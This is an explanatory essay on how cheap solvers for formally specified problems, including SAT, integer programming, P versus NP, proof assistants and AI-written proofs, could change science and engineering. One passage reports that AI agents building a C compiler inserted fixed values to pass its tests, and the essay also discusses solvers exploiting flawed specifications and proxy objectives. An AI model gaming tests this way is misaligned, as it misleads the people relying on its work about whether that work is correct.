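# What cheap solvers for formally specified problems would do to science and engineering

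## What a formally specified problem is, and what it means to solve one cheaply

A formally specified problem is one stated exactly enough for a machine to check any proposed answer. The statement, called the *formal specification*, fixes what counts as a solution and leaves nothing to the checker's judgment. A mathematician who writes a theorem in a logical language and looks for a proof has such a problem. So does a programmer who has written down exactly what a sorting routine must do with every possible list, or a chip designer who has a formula for scoring circuit layouts. Most problems in science and engineering do not start out this way. "Make the bridge safe" is a sensible instruction to an engineer, but a machine can't check a design against it because it leaves open what counts as safe.

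For a given formal specification, a *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. A *solver* is any system, whether a conventional algorithm or an AI model, that searches for an answer the checker will accept. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. For example, a completed sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to fill in. If the checker is reliable, nobody has to trust the solver or understand how it works.

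### A map in three colours

One example is to colour each of four regions of Australia red, green or blue so that neighbouring regions have different colours. The regions are Western Australia (WA), the Northern Territory (NT), South Australia (SA) and Queensland (Q), and their five shared borders are WA–NT, WA–SA, NT–SA, NT–Q and SA–Q.

*Lecture 17* (Vadhan, 2021), a set of notes for a Harvard algorithms course, gives a recipe for turning any such map into yes/no variables. Each pair of a region and a colour gets one variable, so this map needs twelve. The variable "WA-red" is true if Western Australia is red and false otherwise. The rules become clauses, each made of short statements joined by "or", and a clause holds if at least one of its statements is true.

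- Every region has a colour: (WA-red or WA-green or WA-blue), and likewise for the other three regions. That makes four clauses.
- Neighbours differ: (not WA-red or not NT-red), and likewise for every border and every colour. Five borders times three colours makes fifteen clauses.

The formal specification is the list of nineteen clauses, and a solution is any setting of the twelve variables that makes all nineteen true. Computer scientists call this kind of problem Boolean satisfiability, or SAT.

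One candidate colours WA red, NT green, SA blue and Q red. Each of the first four clauses contains one true variable, so those hold. A border clause fails only if both of its regions have the colour it names. Only one region is green and only one is blue, so no green or blue clause can fail. WA and Q are both red, but they share no border, so no clause connects them. All nineteen clauses hold, and the checker accepts the candidate. If Q were green instead, the clause (not NT-green or not Q-green) would fail, and the checker would reject the candidate.

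The nineteen clauses don't forbid a region from having two colours at once. The omission is harmless here because WA, NT and SA all touch one another and use up the three colours between them. But if Tasmania, an island with no land borders, is added, the clauses can be satisfied by colouring it red, green and blue at once. Vadhan leaves out the rule against multiple colours on purpose and has the program pick one of the colours afterwards. An author who had forgotten the rule would have made a *specification error*, a difference between the formal specification and what its author wanted.

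There are 4,096 ways to set twelve yes/no variables, six of which pass, and a computer can try them all. But each added region multiplies the number of candidates, while the time needed to check one candidate grows only in proportion to the number of clauses. In 2016 the US Federal Communications Commission ran an auction to free up wireless spectrum. It had to fit television stations into 23 channels so that stations with overlapping broadcast areas never shared one. This is map colouring with 23 colours, thousands of regions and tens of thousands of borders. A computer can check one proposed allocation almost at once, but the number of possible allocations has more than a thousand digits. Even so, Vadhan reports that solvers solved roughly 99% of the tens of thousands of instances within a minute.

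Map colouring is an *NP problem*, a problem whose proposed answers a machine can check quickly, whether or not anyone can find them quickly. Every NP problem translates into SAT, which is why so much effort has gone into SAT solvers. On the worst instances, every known method becomes impractically slow as the problem grows, and a perfect solver remains theoretical.

Mathematics has a recent and more extreme case of the same gap between finding a solution and checking it. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a polynomial map has a certain easily tested property, another polynomial map can undo it. In July 2026 a mathematician working with the AI system Claude Fable announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Confirming it requires only computing one determinant, which equals −2, and checking that the map sends three different points to the same point. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A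 digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), counted 1,299 coefficients that all had to cancel, and thought brute force highly unlikely to find such a map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result in Isabelle, a *proof assistant*, which is software in which people state theorems and a machine checks the proofs. Their entry is dated the same day as the announcement. It covers every dimension from three upward but not two, where the conjecture is still open.

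### Any answer, or the best one

The map is a *satisfaction problem*, meaning that any answer that passes will do. Finding a proof is another. In an *optimization problem*, answers are scored, and the aim is to find the answer with the best score. The handbook of MiniZinc, a language for stating both kinds of problem, gives an example of the second. A school fete can sell banana cakes at $4.00 and chocolate cakes at $4.50, and has fixed amounts of flour, sugar, butter, cocoa and bananas. The best plan is to bake two of each, which brings in $17 and uses all 500 grams of butter.

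Anyone can confirm that two of each fits the pantry and earns $17. Proving that no other plan earns more requires a further argument, which may be too hard to find for large problems. People who optimize chip layouts or delivery routes often accept a good solution without proof that it is the best.

Specification errors also have different effects in the two cases. If the author of the map problem forgets the border between the Northern Territory and Queensland, twelve colourings pass. Six of them are correct anyway, so a solver that picked among the twelve at random would be right half the time. If the author of the cake problem forgets the limit on butter, 28 plans pass, including the plan to bake nothing, and the pantry has enough butter for 12 of them. But the solver will return the plan with the highest score, three banana cakes and six chocolate, which needs 1,200 grams of butter, more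 than the pantry holds. Optimization favours plans that use as much as the limits allow, so if the missing limit would have ruled out the highest-scoring plan, the answer is wrong every time.

Real solvers for satisfaction problems return the first answer they find rather than a random one, and the easiest to find may well be unintended. Optimization has a further weakness, because its score may not match the goal people really have. The cake model, for example, maximizes takings on the assumption that every cake sells. A measurable score that stands in for the real goal is called a *proxy objective*, and a plan can do well on it while serving the goal badly.

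### How solvers work

The older solvers are search algorithms. A SAT solver guesses a value for one variable, works out everything that follows, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause ruling out the combination of guesses that caused it, then backs up. On the four-region map, two guesses are enough. If the solver guesses red for WA, neither NT nor SA can be red. If it then guesses green for NT, SA has to be blue, which leaves only red for Queensland. The solver can also prove that a problem has no solution by combining clauses. For example, "A or B" and "not A or C" together give "B or C". If a chain of such steps ends in an empty clause, the original clauses cannot all hold.

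SAT solvers cannot easily maximize or minimize anything, as Held (2022) tells University of Bonn students in *Exercise*. One workaround is to ask a series of yes/no questions, such as whether three colours suffice and then whether two do. Integer programming can maximize or minimize a score directly. Its solvers commonly begin by allowing fractions. For the cakes, this gives three banana cakes and one and a third chocolate, worth $18, so no whole-number plan can beat $18. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. The best total is $16.50 with at most one chocolate cake and $17 with at least two, so $17 is the best possible.

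These methods can be sensitive to small changes in how a problem is written. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who spent years building verification tools, describes program verifiers in which renaming a variable or reordering some statements made a previously successful proof fail or time out.

The newer family consists of AI models that propose answers for a checker to accept or reject. A language model writes a candidate proof, the proof assistant finds the faulty step, and the model tries again. Donaldson calls the model a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates", whose mistakes can waste time but cannot get a false proof past a sound checker. He says this ability improved sharply with the leading models of late 2025, and he used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof assistant he had never worked with before. He is less sure that AI makes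 a difference to exhaustive search, since a clever model does not reduce the number of cases a search has to cover. He guesses that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a hard SAT instance. If he is right, the older algorithms will still be used for much of what they do now.

### What "cheap" means

Getting an answer can take a lot of money, time or expert labour, and for proofs about software the labour has mattered most. *Formal verification* means proving that a program or circuit meets its formal specification on every input that the stated assumptions allow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code. In what he calls a wild guess, Kleppmann puts the number of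 people who can write such proofs at a few hundred worldwide. He argues that for most software, living with bugs has cost less than proving there are none.

AI could replace much of that labour with computing, and by one measure the price of that computing is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year overall, and between 16- and 19-fold for mathematics. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question; within 18 months it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after AI first reaches a given level, and after two years the decline slows to under fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye warn against reading the figures as exact.

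Other measures show much smaller price declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices and adjusted it for the quality of the models on sale. The index fell by roughly half each year. The price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling, because newer models "reason" at length and the extra text costs more than the lower rates save. Even within mathematics, estimates depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of problems and a 3.2-fold fall on a harder one.

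Roodman and Bye's measure is probably more relevant for someone who has a checker and a problem that AI can already solve, because that person can use the cheapest model whose answer passes. Someone who always wants the newest model for the hardest problems is closer to Zhu's buyer. None of these figures includes the cost of writing the specification.

### Where errors get in

A checked answer is only as reliable as its *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the check to be valid. Errors can enter the trusted base in three places.

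A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written. It cannot check whether the theorem and the definitions it relies on match what the author intended. Donaldson therefore thinks reviewing and testing specifications matters more now that AI writes the proofs.

A proof about a program depends on assumptions about the program's surroundings. Donaldson's team built a tool that could prove programs for graphics chips free of a common kind of bug. Audiences kept asking him whether they could trust the compiler, the software that translates such a program into machine code. One of his students later wrote a testing tool that found more than 50 bugs in compilers of this type. A proof about the program carries over to the chip only if the compiler translates the program faithfully.

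Kleppmann regards bugs in the checker as the least of the worries for proof assistants, whose core is a small program that people have verified separately. Larger tools have a poorer record. Donaldson and colleagues tested commercial programs that chip companies rely on to confirm that two versions of a design are equivalent, and found that some could be made to "prove" false statements. The makers have since fixed the bugs. Donaldson is not fully convinced that such bugs do much damage in practice.

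### Three forecasts

Cheap solving has given rise to three forecasts:

- Engineers will formalize far more of their work, because a problem in formal terms will be one that a machine can solve for very little.
- Stating the problem correctly will remain the limit on what people can get done, however good solvers become.
- Stronger solvers will make wrong specifications more harmful, because they will be better at finding answers that pass the check and defeat its purpose.

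All three predictions could come true together. Kleppmann makes a version of the first for software and accepts part of the second, since he expects that once proofs are automatic, the hard part will be defining the specification. He hopes AI will help with that too through *autoformalization*, the machine translation of informal mathematics or requirements into a formal language, and he thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable.

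People who disagree about the forecasts mostly disagree about three questions of fact: how much of what scientists and engineers want can be stated formally, whether people will bother to state it formally when they can, and whether anyone can catch errors in the specification before acting on the answer. On the second question, Kleppmann suspects that habit will soon limit formal verification more than technology does.

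## What a perfect solver could and could not do

The three forecasts predate the AI systems that now make them pressing. Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have asked what would follow if every NP problem were easy to solve. An algorithm counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve. Every problem in P is also an NP problem, but nobody knows whether every NP problem is in P, which would make the two classes the same (P = NP).

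Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). In June 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that he did not expect a proof either way in his lifetime. By late November AI systems had settled a related algebraic question, and Basu and Sabin quote another theorist, Scott Aaronson, who felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

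So a perfect solver is probably impossible. Imagining one still helps show the limits of real solvers, because no real solver can supply by searching what a perfect one could not. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, named the world where P = NP Algorithmica. He assumed that everyone there would know an algorithm for NP problems that was fast in practice as well as in theory.

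### Why one algorithm would be enough

Since every NP problem translates into SAT, a fast algorithm for SAT would solve them all. Many other problems have this property, and *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (Wigderson, 2009) uses the example of fitting suitcases into the trunk of a car. To prove a theorem, a program translates the theorem and the rules for checking proofs into a set of suitcase and trunk sizes. The packing algorithm finds an arrangement, and a reverse translation turns it into a proof. If the suitcases don't fit, the theorem has no proof of the permitted length. The translation is built mainly from the rules for checking, so the method works for any problem with a fast checker.

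### Proofs, theories and designs

Mathematics is the clearest case. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most 20,000 pages is an NP problem, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly. Wigderson guesses that Andrew Wiles's 200-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might fill 20,000 pages if every logical step were written out, and that a simple program could then check it in one second. Impagliazzo says that in Algorithmica, a computer could find such a proof in a time roughly in line with its length.

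Without a page limit, the list of possible proofs never ends, and the search may not end either. With a limit, a "no" from the solver means only that the statement has no proof within that limit, so a mathematician would raise it and ask again. In 1956, before anyone had defined NP, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote in a letter that a fast enough procedure for such a search would let machines replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (Aaronson, 2005) quotes the letter.

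Knowing that a statement is true is different from understanding why. In a comment on Barak (2013), *Reasons to care*, the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell thought a fast algorithm would almost surely reveal whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was true. He was less sure that it would produce a proof people could follow.

Aaronson thinks the larger consequence of a fast algorithm for NP problems is that people could find the smallest circuit that outputs a table of stock prices, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. A circuit here is a network of logic gates that takes a position in the data and returns the entry there. The problem is in NP because a checker can run a proposed circuit on every position and count its gates.

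The squares of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 show why small circuits are valuable. Written out, the squares fill about 5,500 digits. A circuit that multiplies a number by itself can be much smaller than one that stores all those digits. A solver searching for the smallest circuit that produces the squares would therefore tend to find multiplication, or something equivalent, even if the data weren't labelled as squares. The circuit might then give the right answer for 1,001, which was not in the data. Finding a short rule that accounts for observations and predicts new ones is a large part of building a scientific theory, and in Algorithmica it would be automatic.

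Impagliazzo applied the same idea to human skills. Given enough examples of correct and incorrect English sentences, a computer would look for the simplest program that sorted them as an expert does. This assumes that people parse sentences using some fairly simple procedure. In the LessWrong discussion *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* (3-SAT is SAT with three statements in each clause), one participant raised a similar doubt about Aaronson's examples, replying that the smallest circuit for stock prices might not give anyone much understanding. The circuit would still capture any regularity in the prices, which a trader could use to predict them, at least until other traders had the same solver and the regularity disappeared.

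A perfect solver could solve optimization problems the way people use SAT solvers today, through a series of yes/no questions about whether a solution better than a given score exists. If chip layouts are scored in whole numbers from zero to a million, with lower scores better, twenty questions are enough to find the best layout, and the solver's last "no" proves that nothing better exists. Impagliazzo expected chip designers to replace rules of thumb with exactly optimal layouts, and programmers to describe the output they wanted instead of writing instructions for computing it. O'Donnell expected a more modest gain for delivery companies, perhaps 5% shorter routes.

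### What would happen to codes

Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secrets over the internet. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. This depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying 23 by 67 to get 1,541 is easy, but finding the factors of 1,541 takes some searching. Wigderson notes that even the best methods known fail on 1,000-digit numbers. RSA, one of the most widely used public-key systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring.

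In Algorithmica factoring is no longer difficult, because it is an NP problem: multiplying a proposed pair of factors quickly shows whether they are correct. Other public-key systems fail for a similar reason. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) explains that if a function is easy to compute, a checker can test any guess at its input. An eavesdropper who has the public key and an encrypted message can guess the original message and any random digits the system added, encrypt the guess, and see whether the result matches. A solver needs only that test to find the original. Digital signatures, which people use to authenticate payments and software, would fail too, because the program that verifies a signature is a checker, and a solver could find a forgery that it accepts.

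Impagliazzo concluded that a computer could no longer identify people by what they know and would have to rely on physical measurements instead. One kind of code, the one-time pad, would still be secure. It uses a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Every possible message of that length corresponds to some key, so even with a solver, an eavesdropper has no way to check whether a guess is right.

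Codes could also fail without P = NP. Wigderson says there are good reasons to think that factoring is not among the hardest NP problems, so it might have a fast algorithm even if P ≠ NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would not guarantee that any code was safe either, because it would show only that some instances of a problem are hard, and a code is safe only if nearly every instance it generates is hard.

A proof of P = NP might not break codes if the algorithm were too slow to use. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. They reported on 28 November 2026 that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption. A day earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that AI companies would soon release a major theoretical advance in codebreaking that posed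 no imminent danger to systems in use. He had also heard rumours of more dangerous breaks but knew no specifics.

### A box that maximizes anything

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a perfect solver in a form closer to machine learning. His post, *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019), imagines a box called Opt. Its input is a program U that takes a string of n bits (zeros and ones) and returns a number. Its output is the string that gets the highest number:

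Opt(U) = argmaxₓ U(x)

Using Opt takes as much computation as running U n times. In the map-colouring example, U could take a setting of the twelve variables and count how many of the nineteen clauses hold. Trying every setting means running U 4,096 times, but Opt would need only as much computation as twelve runs. With 100 variables, trying every setting would take about 10³⁰ runs, and Opt would need the equivalent of 100. Christiano wanted to know whether people could use such a box to make a safe AI system, given how easily they could use it to make an agent that pursues reward. He did not suggest that anyone could build the box.

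An engineer can check whether a circuit ever gives a wrong output with one call to Opt. Here U runs the circuit on an input and returns 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the highest score is 0, the circuit is correct.

Now suppose the engineer has no circuit yet and wants Opt to find one that works on every input. U has to score each proposed circuit by whether it is always right. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many for U to try. U could check the circuit quickly by calling Opt, but then U would no longer be an ordinary program, and Opt accepts only ordinary programs.

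The request has two nested quantifiers: *there exists* a circuit such that, *for all* inputs, the circuit is right. One call to Opt can deal with either quantifier alone. Buck, a commenter on Christiano's post, called Opt "an NP oracle, not a Σ2P oracle", where Σ₂P is the class of problems with this "there exists, for all" form. As a partial remedy, Buck suggested obtaining a design by any means and using Opt to search for an input on which it behaves badly. If there is one, the design is not run, so in the worst case the system does nothing.

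If P = NP, the restriction disappears, because the solver is then an ordinary program whose code anyone can copy into U. Impagliazzo explains how a designer would use this to find the smallest circuit that computes a given function. The designer first uses the solver to build a fast test of whether a proposed circuit is correct, which searches for an input where the circuit gives the wrong output. With that test as the checker, finding a small correct circuit becomes an NP problem, and the designer uses the solver again.

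Nesting makes the computation slower, but any fixed number of levels is still fast by the theorists' definition. Suppose that trying a circuit on one input takes n steps, and that the solver's running time is the square of its checker's. Testing a circuit on all inputs then takes n² steps, finding the circuit takes n⁴, and a third level would take n⁸. As far as anyone knows, the argument does not extend to problems in which the number of levels grows with the size of the problem, such as perfect play in a board game on larger and larger boards.

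### Proposing and refuting

Engineers cannot rely on P = NP, so they often handle nested problems by alternating between two searches. The first search finds a design that works on a short list of test inputs. The second looks for an input on which the design fails. If it finds one, that input goes on the list and the first search runs again. Computer scientists call this *counterexample-guided synthesis*.

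A small example is the problem of finding whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to 9, such that ax + b is at least x² and at most x² + 4 for every whole number x from 0 to 4. There are 100 candidate pairs.

1. The list of test inputs is empty, so any pair will do. The proposer offers a = 0 and b = 0. The refuter answers with x = 4, where the result is 0 and should be between 16 and 20.
2. The proposer now needs 4a + b to be between 16 and 20. Thirteen pairs qualify, and it offers a = 3 and b = 4. The refuter answers with x = 2, where the result is 10 and should be at most 8.
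3. Only one pair passes at both x = 4 and x = 2, namely a = 4 and b = 0. It gives 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, all within the limits. The refuter finds no failure, and the search is over.

Two counterexamples removed 99 of the 100 pairs, and the proposer never used x = 0, 1 or 3. A checker could have tried all five inputs in a problem this small, but it can't try 10³⁸. With that many inputs, the method is useful if a few of them are enough to rule out nearly all the bad designs. But in the worst case, each counterexample eliminates only one design, and the loop has to try every design.

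### Worst cases and ordinary ones

P and NP are defined by worst cases. An algorithm that is fast on almost every input but very slow on a few does not count as fast, although an engineer might find it very useful. The solvers in the US spectrum auction, for example, were quick on nearly every instance. Aaronson wrote in 2005 that the known methods for 3-SAT solve some instances quickly but easily fail on others. Barak suspects that part of the solvers' success comes from people learning which problems to give them. He adds that it is easy to generate random instances that defeat every known algorithm.

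Solvers have been able to improve so much without breaking encryption partly because cryptographers choose hard instances on purpose, while delivery routes and chip layouts are hard only by accident. Fortnow uses the name "Optiland" for the present situation, in which AI and other advances bring most of the benefits of P = NP and encryption still holds.

A major theoretical result can also have no direct use. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that solving SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 by finding an algorithm that takes less than exponential time. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A proof of P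 = NP might also have no direct use. An algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as fast, yet it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for a two-bit input. Barak thinks such an algorithm is very unlikely, because natural problems tend either to have fairly efficient solutions or to be exponentially hard.

Impagliazzo asked whether it would be enough for NP problems to be easy on average. He called that world Heuristica and gave two reasons why it might fall well short of Algorithmica. One is that average-case solvers may fail on nested problems, such as finding the smallest correct circuit. A test for correctness that works on most circuits may fail on the smallest correct ones, which are rare and are the ones the designer wants.

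His other reason concerns problems that arise from earlier solutions. In Heuristica, unlike in Algorithmica, the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose solving takes twice as long as thinking up. A first problem that took one day to think up then takes two more days to solve. If its solution leads to a second problem, that one has taken three days to reach and takes six to solve, so a third has taken nine days to reach. At that rate, the eleventh takes 59,049 days, or about 160 years, to reach.

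### What no solver supplies

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A perfect solver for NP problems would not change this, because a run that never ends gives the checker nothing finite to check. The solver could answer a bounded version, such as whether any input of a given length makes a program run for more than a million steps. Barak argues that most questions people care about are bounded in this way, so the practical issue is how long the answer takes.

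Missing data is a more common obstacle. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest number of regions the lines can make inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. A solver given these counts and asked for a simple rule would probably return "keep doubling", which fits all five but predicts 32 regions for six points, when the correct number is 31. The solver would need the count for six points to rule out doubling, however much computing it did on the first five.

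How much this matters depends on the field. O'Donnell thought that a lack of labelled examples limited machine learning more than slow algorithms did. Barak replied that examples and computation can partly substitute for each other, because people make the computation manageable by using more examples than they strictly need. A perfect solver would learn as much as the examples allow, which could be a great deal, but it could not add information that they lack.

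A solver also needs someone to state what is wanted. Wigderson writes that if P = NP, the design of new drugs, cheap energy and safer transport would become trivial, given detailed constraints. He points out that buyers can judge a new phone by its measurable speed, weight and price, and concedes that style is harder to quantify. But a solver needs a program that can judge a design before anyone builds it. For a drug, that program would have to predict what the drug does in the human body.

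Wigderson knew that most scientific standards are informal, and thought this was often because nobody had a reason to make them exact. He gave the physicists at the Large Hadron Collider as an example of people who did. The machine was to produce billions of particle collisions a second, far more data than anyone could store, and fewer than one in a million would contain anything new. So the physicists had to write programs that decided, within moments, which data to keep. If someone proved P = NP, he expected people to put far more effort into making standards exact, because a solver could then find answers that met any standard they managed to specify.

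## The forecast that engineers will formalize because it pays

Several people who build or study verification tools now expect Wigderson's prediction to come true in software, even without P = NP, because AI is making proofs easy to produce.

Kleppmann gave three reasons in December 2025. First, proofs are getting cheaper. Language models already write them under an expert's guidance, and he expects the process to become fully automatic within a few years. Second, someone has to review AI-written code, and he would rather have the AI prove that the code is correct. Third, a proof checker catches language models' mistakes. He imagines programmers ignoring AI-written code the way they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces.

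De Moura, who created Lean and works for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, puts more weight on the need for proof in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026). He argues that people stop reading code carefully once it is usually right, and that careful reading was never enough. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed through two years of code review. Tests can mislead too. AI agents built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, and de Moura says it contains fixed values put there to pass its tests. A proof covers every input, so storing the answers to particular tests doesn't help. He concludes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true only if the formal specification states the right requirements.

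He thinks specifications will often be manageable, because a slow, simple program can serve as the specification for a fast one. For example, a routine that tries every ordering of a list of numbers until it finds a sorted one is very slow, but it defines exactly what a fast sorting routine must return.

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal verification company Galois, argues for formalizing on security grounds. It points out that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can search for bugs in the same way and need only one, so defenders have to find them all. Galois therefore proposes proving the correctness of a system's critical parts, such as those that control access or keep programs out of each other's memory. The argument assumes that large programs contain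 more bugs than defenders can find and fix before attackers find them.

### When formalizing pays

Kleppmann's point that living with bugs has usually cost less than proving their absence can be turned into a break-even rule. Formalizing pays when

expected loss avoided > specification + proof + upkeep

Upkeep means revising the specification when requirements change and repairing the proof when the code changes. A cheap solver removes most of the cost of producing and repairing proofs, but people still have to pay for the specification and its revisions.

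The seL4 operating-system kernel shows how large each cost can be. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports the effort that went into the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The paper's dollar figures imply about $139,000 per person-year, so the table uses $140,000.

| Work | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | $308,000 |
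| Writing the specifications | 0.6 (seven months) | $82,000 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 | $1.26 million |
| Proving the kernel correct | 11 | $1.54 million |

Verification cost about $2.9 million in total, or $330 per line. If the kernel stays in use for ten years, verifying it pays off only if it prevents losses averaging $290,000 a year, which is the expected loss from a 1% yearly chance of a $29 million failure. If the tools already existed and the proof were free, only the $82,000 cost of the specifications would remain. Leaving upkeep aside, verification would then pay off if it prevented a 1% yearly chance of an $820,000 failure.

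The $82,000 is probably too low, because some of the cost of getting the specifications right is in the last row of the table. Work on the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the main specification and 200 in a more detailed one. Roughly half of those changes corrected errors in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. A solver can find that a proof fails, but someone still has to decide whether the code or the specification is at fault.

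Maintaining the proof also took a lot of work. Klein and colleagues changed how programs reply to one another's messages, which affected less than 5% of the code. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, longer than writing the specifications had taken. Adding interrupts and memory management took another 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof work. A good solver could have done much of this proof work.

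Some buyers had a reason to choose proof even at the old prices. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, cites an industry rule of thumb that conventional high-level security certification costs $1,000 per line of code. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $8.7 million and provide less assurance than the proof does.

The expected loss also has to fall on whoever pays for the proof. Kleppmann notes that users bear much of the losses from bugs. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes the same problem in open-source software, where every user of a library would benefit from a proof but its maintainers would do most of the work. If proofs were free, maintainers would have less work but would still have to write the specification, and an unpaid maintainer may have no reason to spend even seven months on it.

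### Faster code and better-trained AI

Proofs can also help people make software faster. Kim Morrison, at the organization that develops Lean, had AI rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. De Moura says the AI wrote a readable version, ran the original library's tests on it, and then proved that compressing and decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original, at every compression level.

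AI agents then changed the code repeatedly, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. They could try risky optimizations without a person inspecting each one, because any change that broke the guarantee would fail the check. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that the resulting program, lean-zip, compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust, a language known for speed. Other highly optimized libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory. The agents needed speed and size measurements as well as the proof, because the theorem would also hold for a program that stored the data without shrinking it.

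The need for proofs held back optimization of the seL4 kernel. Klein and colleagues' best unverified version of its message-passing took 188 processor cycles, against 227 for the verified version. They saw no fundamental reason they couldn't verify the faster one, but each optimization needed new proof work, and the gains were often small. Proofs that took little work would remove that obstacle.

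The other incentive comes from how companies train AI. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and adjusts according to the score it gets, so training needs a reliable source of scores. Wei lists five helpful properties:

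- People agree on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the answer.
- Answers can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

A well-specified proof problem usually has the first four. It lacks the fifth, because a proof either passes or fails, but Wei notes that averaging over many problems gives a graded score. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it in advance, for example by writing an answer key or thorough tests. A company that wants AI to do a job well therefore has a reason to make the job checkable first. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), likewise says that what matters is how far an AI can "practice" something.

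Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to check. But he adds that hard-to-check benchmarks tend not to become popular, which leaves few for comparison. The training benefit also goes mainly to companies that train models, though an engineer elsewhere can still use a checker to search for the answer to a single problem. Google's AlphaEvolve does this by proposing and scoring candidates until it finds a good one.

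### What people did when older solvers improved

Integer programming and SAT solving both became much faster long before language models could write proofs, so they offer a test of the forecast. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran old and new integer-programming solvers on the same problems. Better algorithms made the new solvers about 50 times faster, and better computers made them another 20 times faster, so a calculation that took fifteen minutes in 2001 took less than a second in 2020.

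Koch and colleagues were more impressed by the problems that had become solvable at all. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 benchmark problems within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers typically took under two minutes on these. Koch and colleagues caution that the results may exaggerate the progress, because developers had tuned the newer solvers on benchmarks like this one.

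SAT solvers improved in a similar way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so better algorithms had helped roughly as much as twenty years of hardware improvements.

People seem to have formalized more as a result. Koch and colleagues write that modelling practices depend on what current solvers can handle. Gurobi (2017), a solver company, describes a production plan with about 1.6 million variables that took 1.5 hours to solve in 1997 and 59 seconds in 2003. The earliest software in the comparison would have needed about a month, which is too slow for a factory that plans week by week.

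Better solvers also attracted new kinds of users. In *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), statisticians used integer programming to choose a small set of variables that predict an outcome. They cited an estimate that software improvements alone had made solvers 780,000 times faster since 1991. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) applies the same methods to machine learning and reports that solvers are still improving. According to AlphaGalileo's *An Overview of Mathematical Programming Solvers* (2026), such solvers are now widely used for planning and scheduling in manufacturing, transport and energy.

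Chip companies rely on tools like those Donaldson tested, which compare two versions of a design. The break-even rule helps explain why. A single hardware bug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to De Moura, and specifying the new design takes almost no work because the old version serves as its specification.

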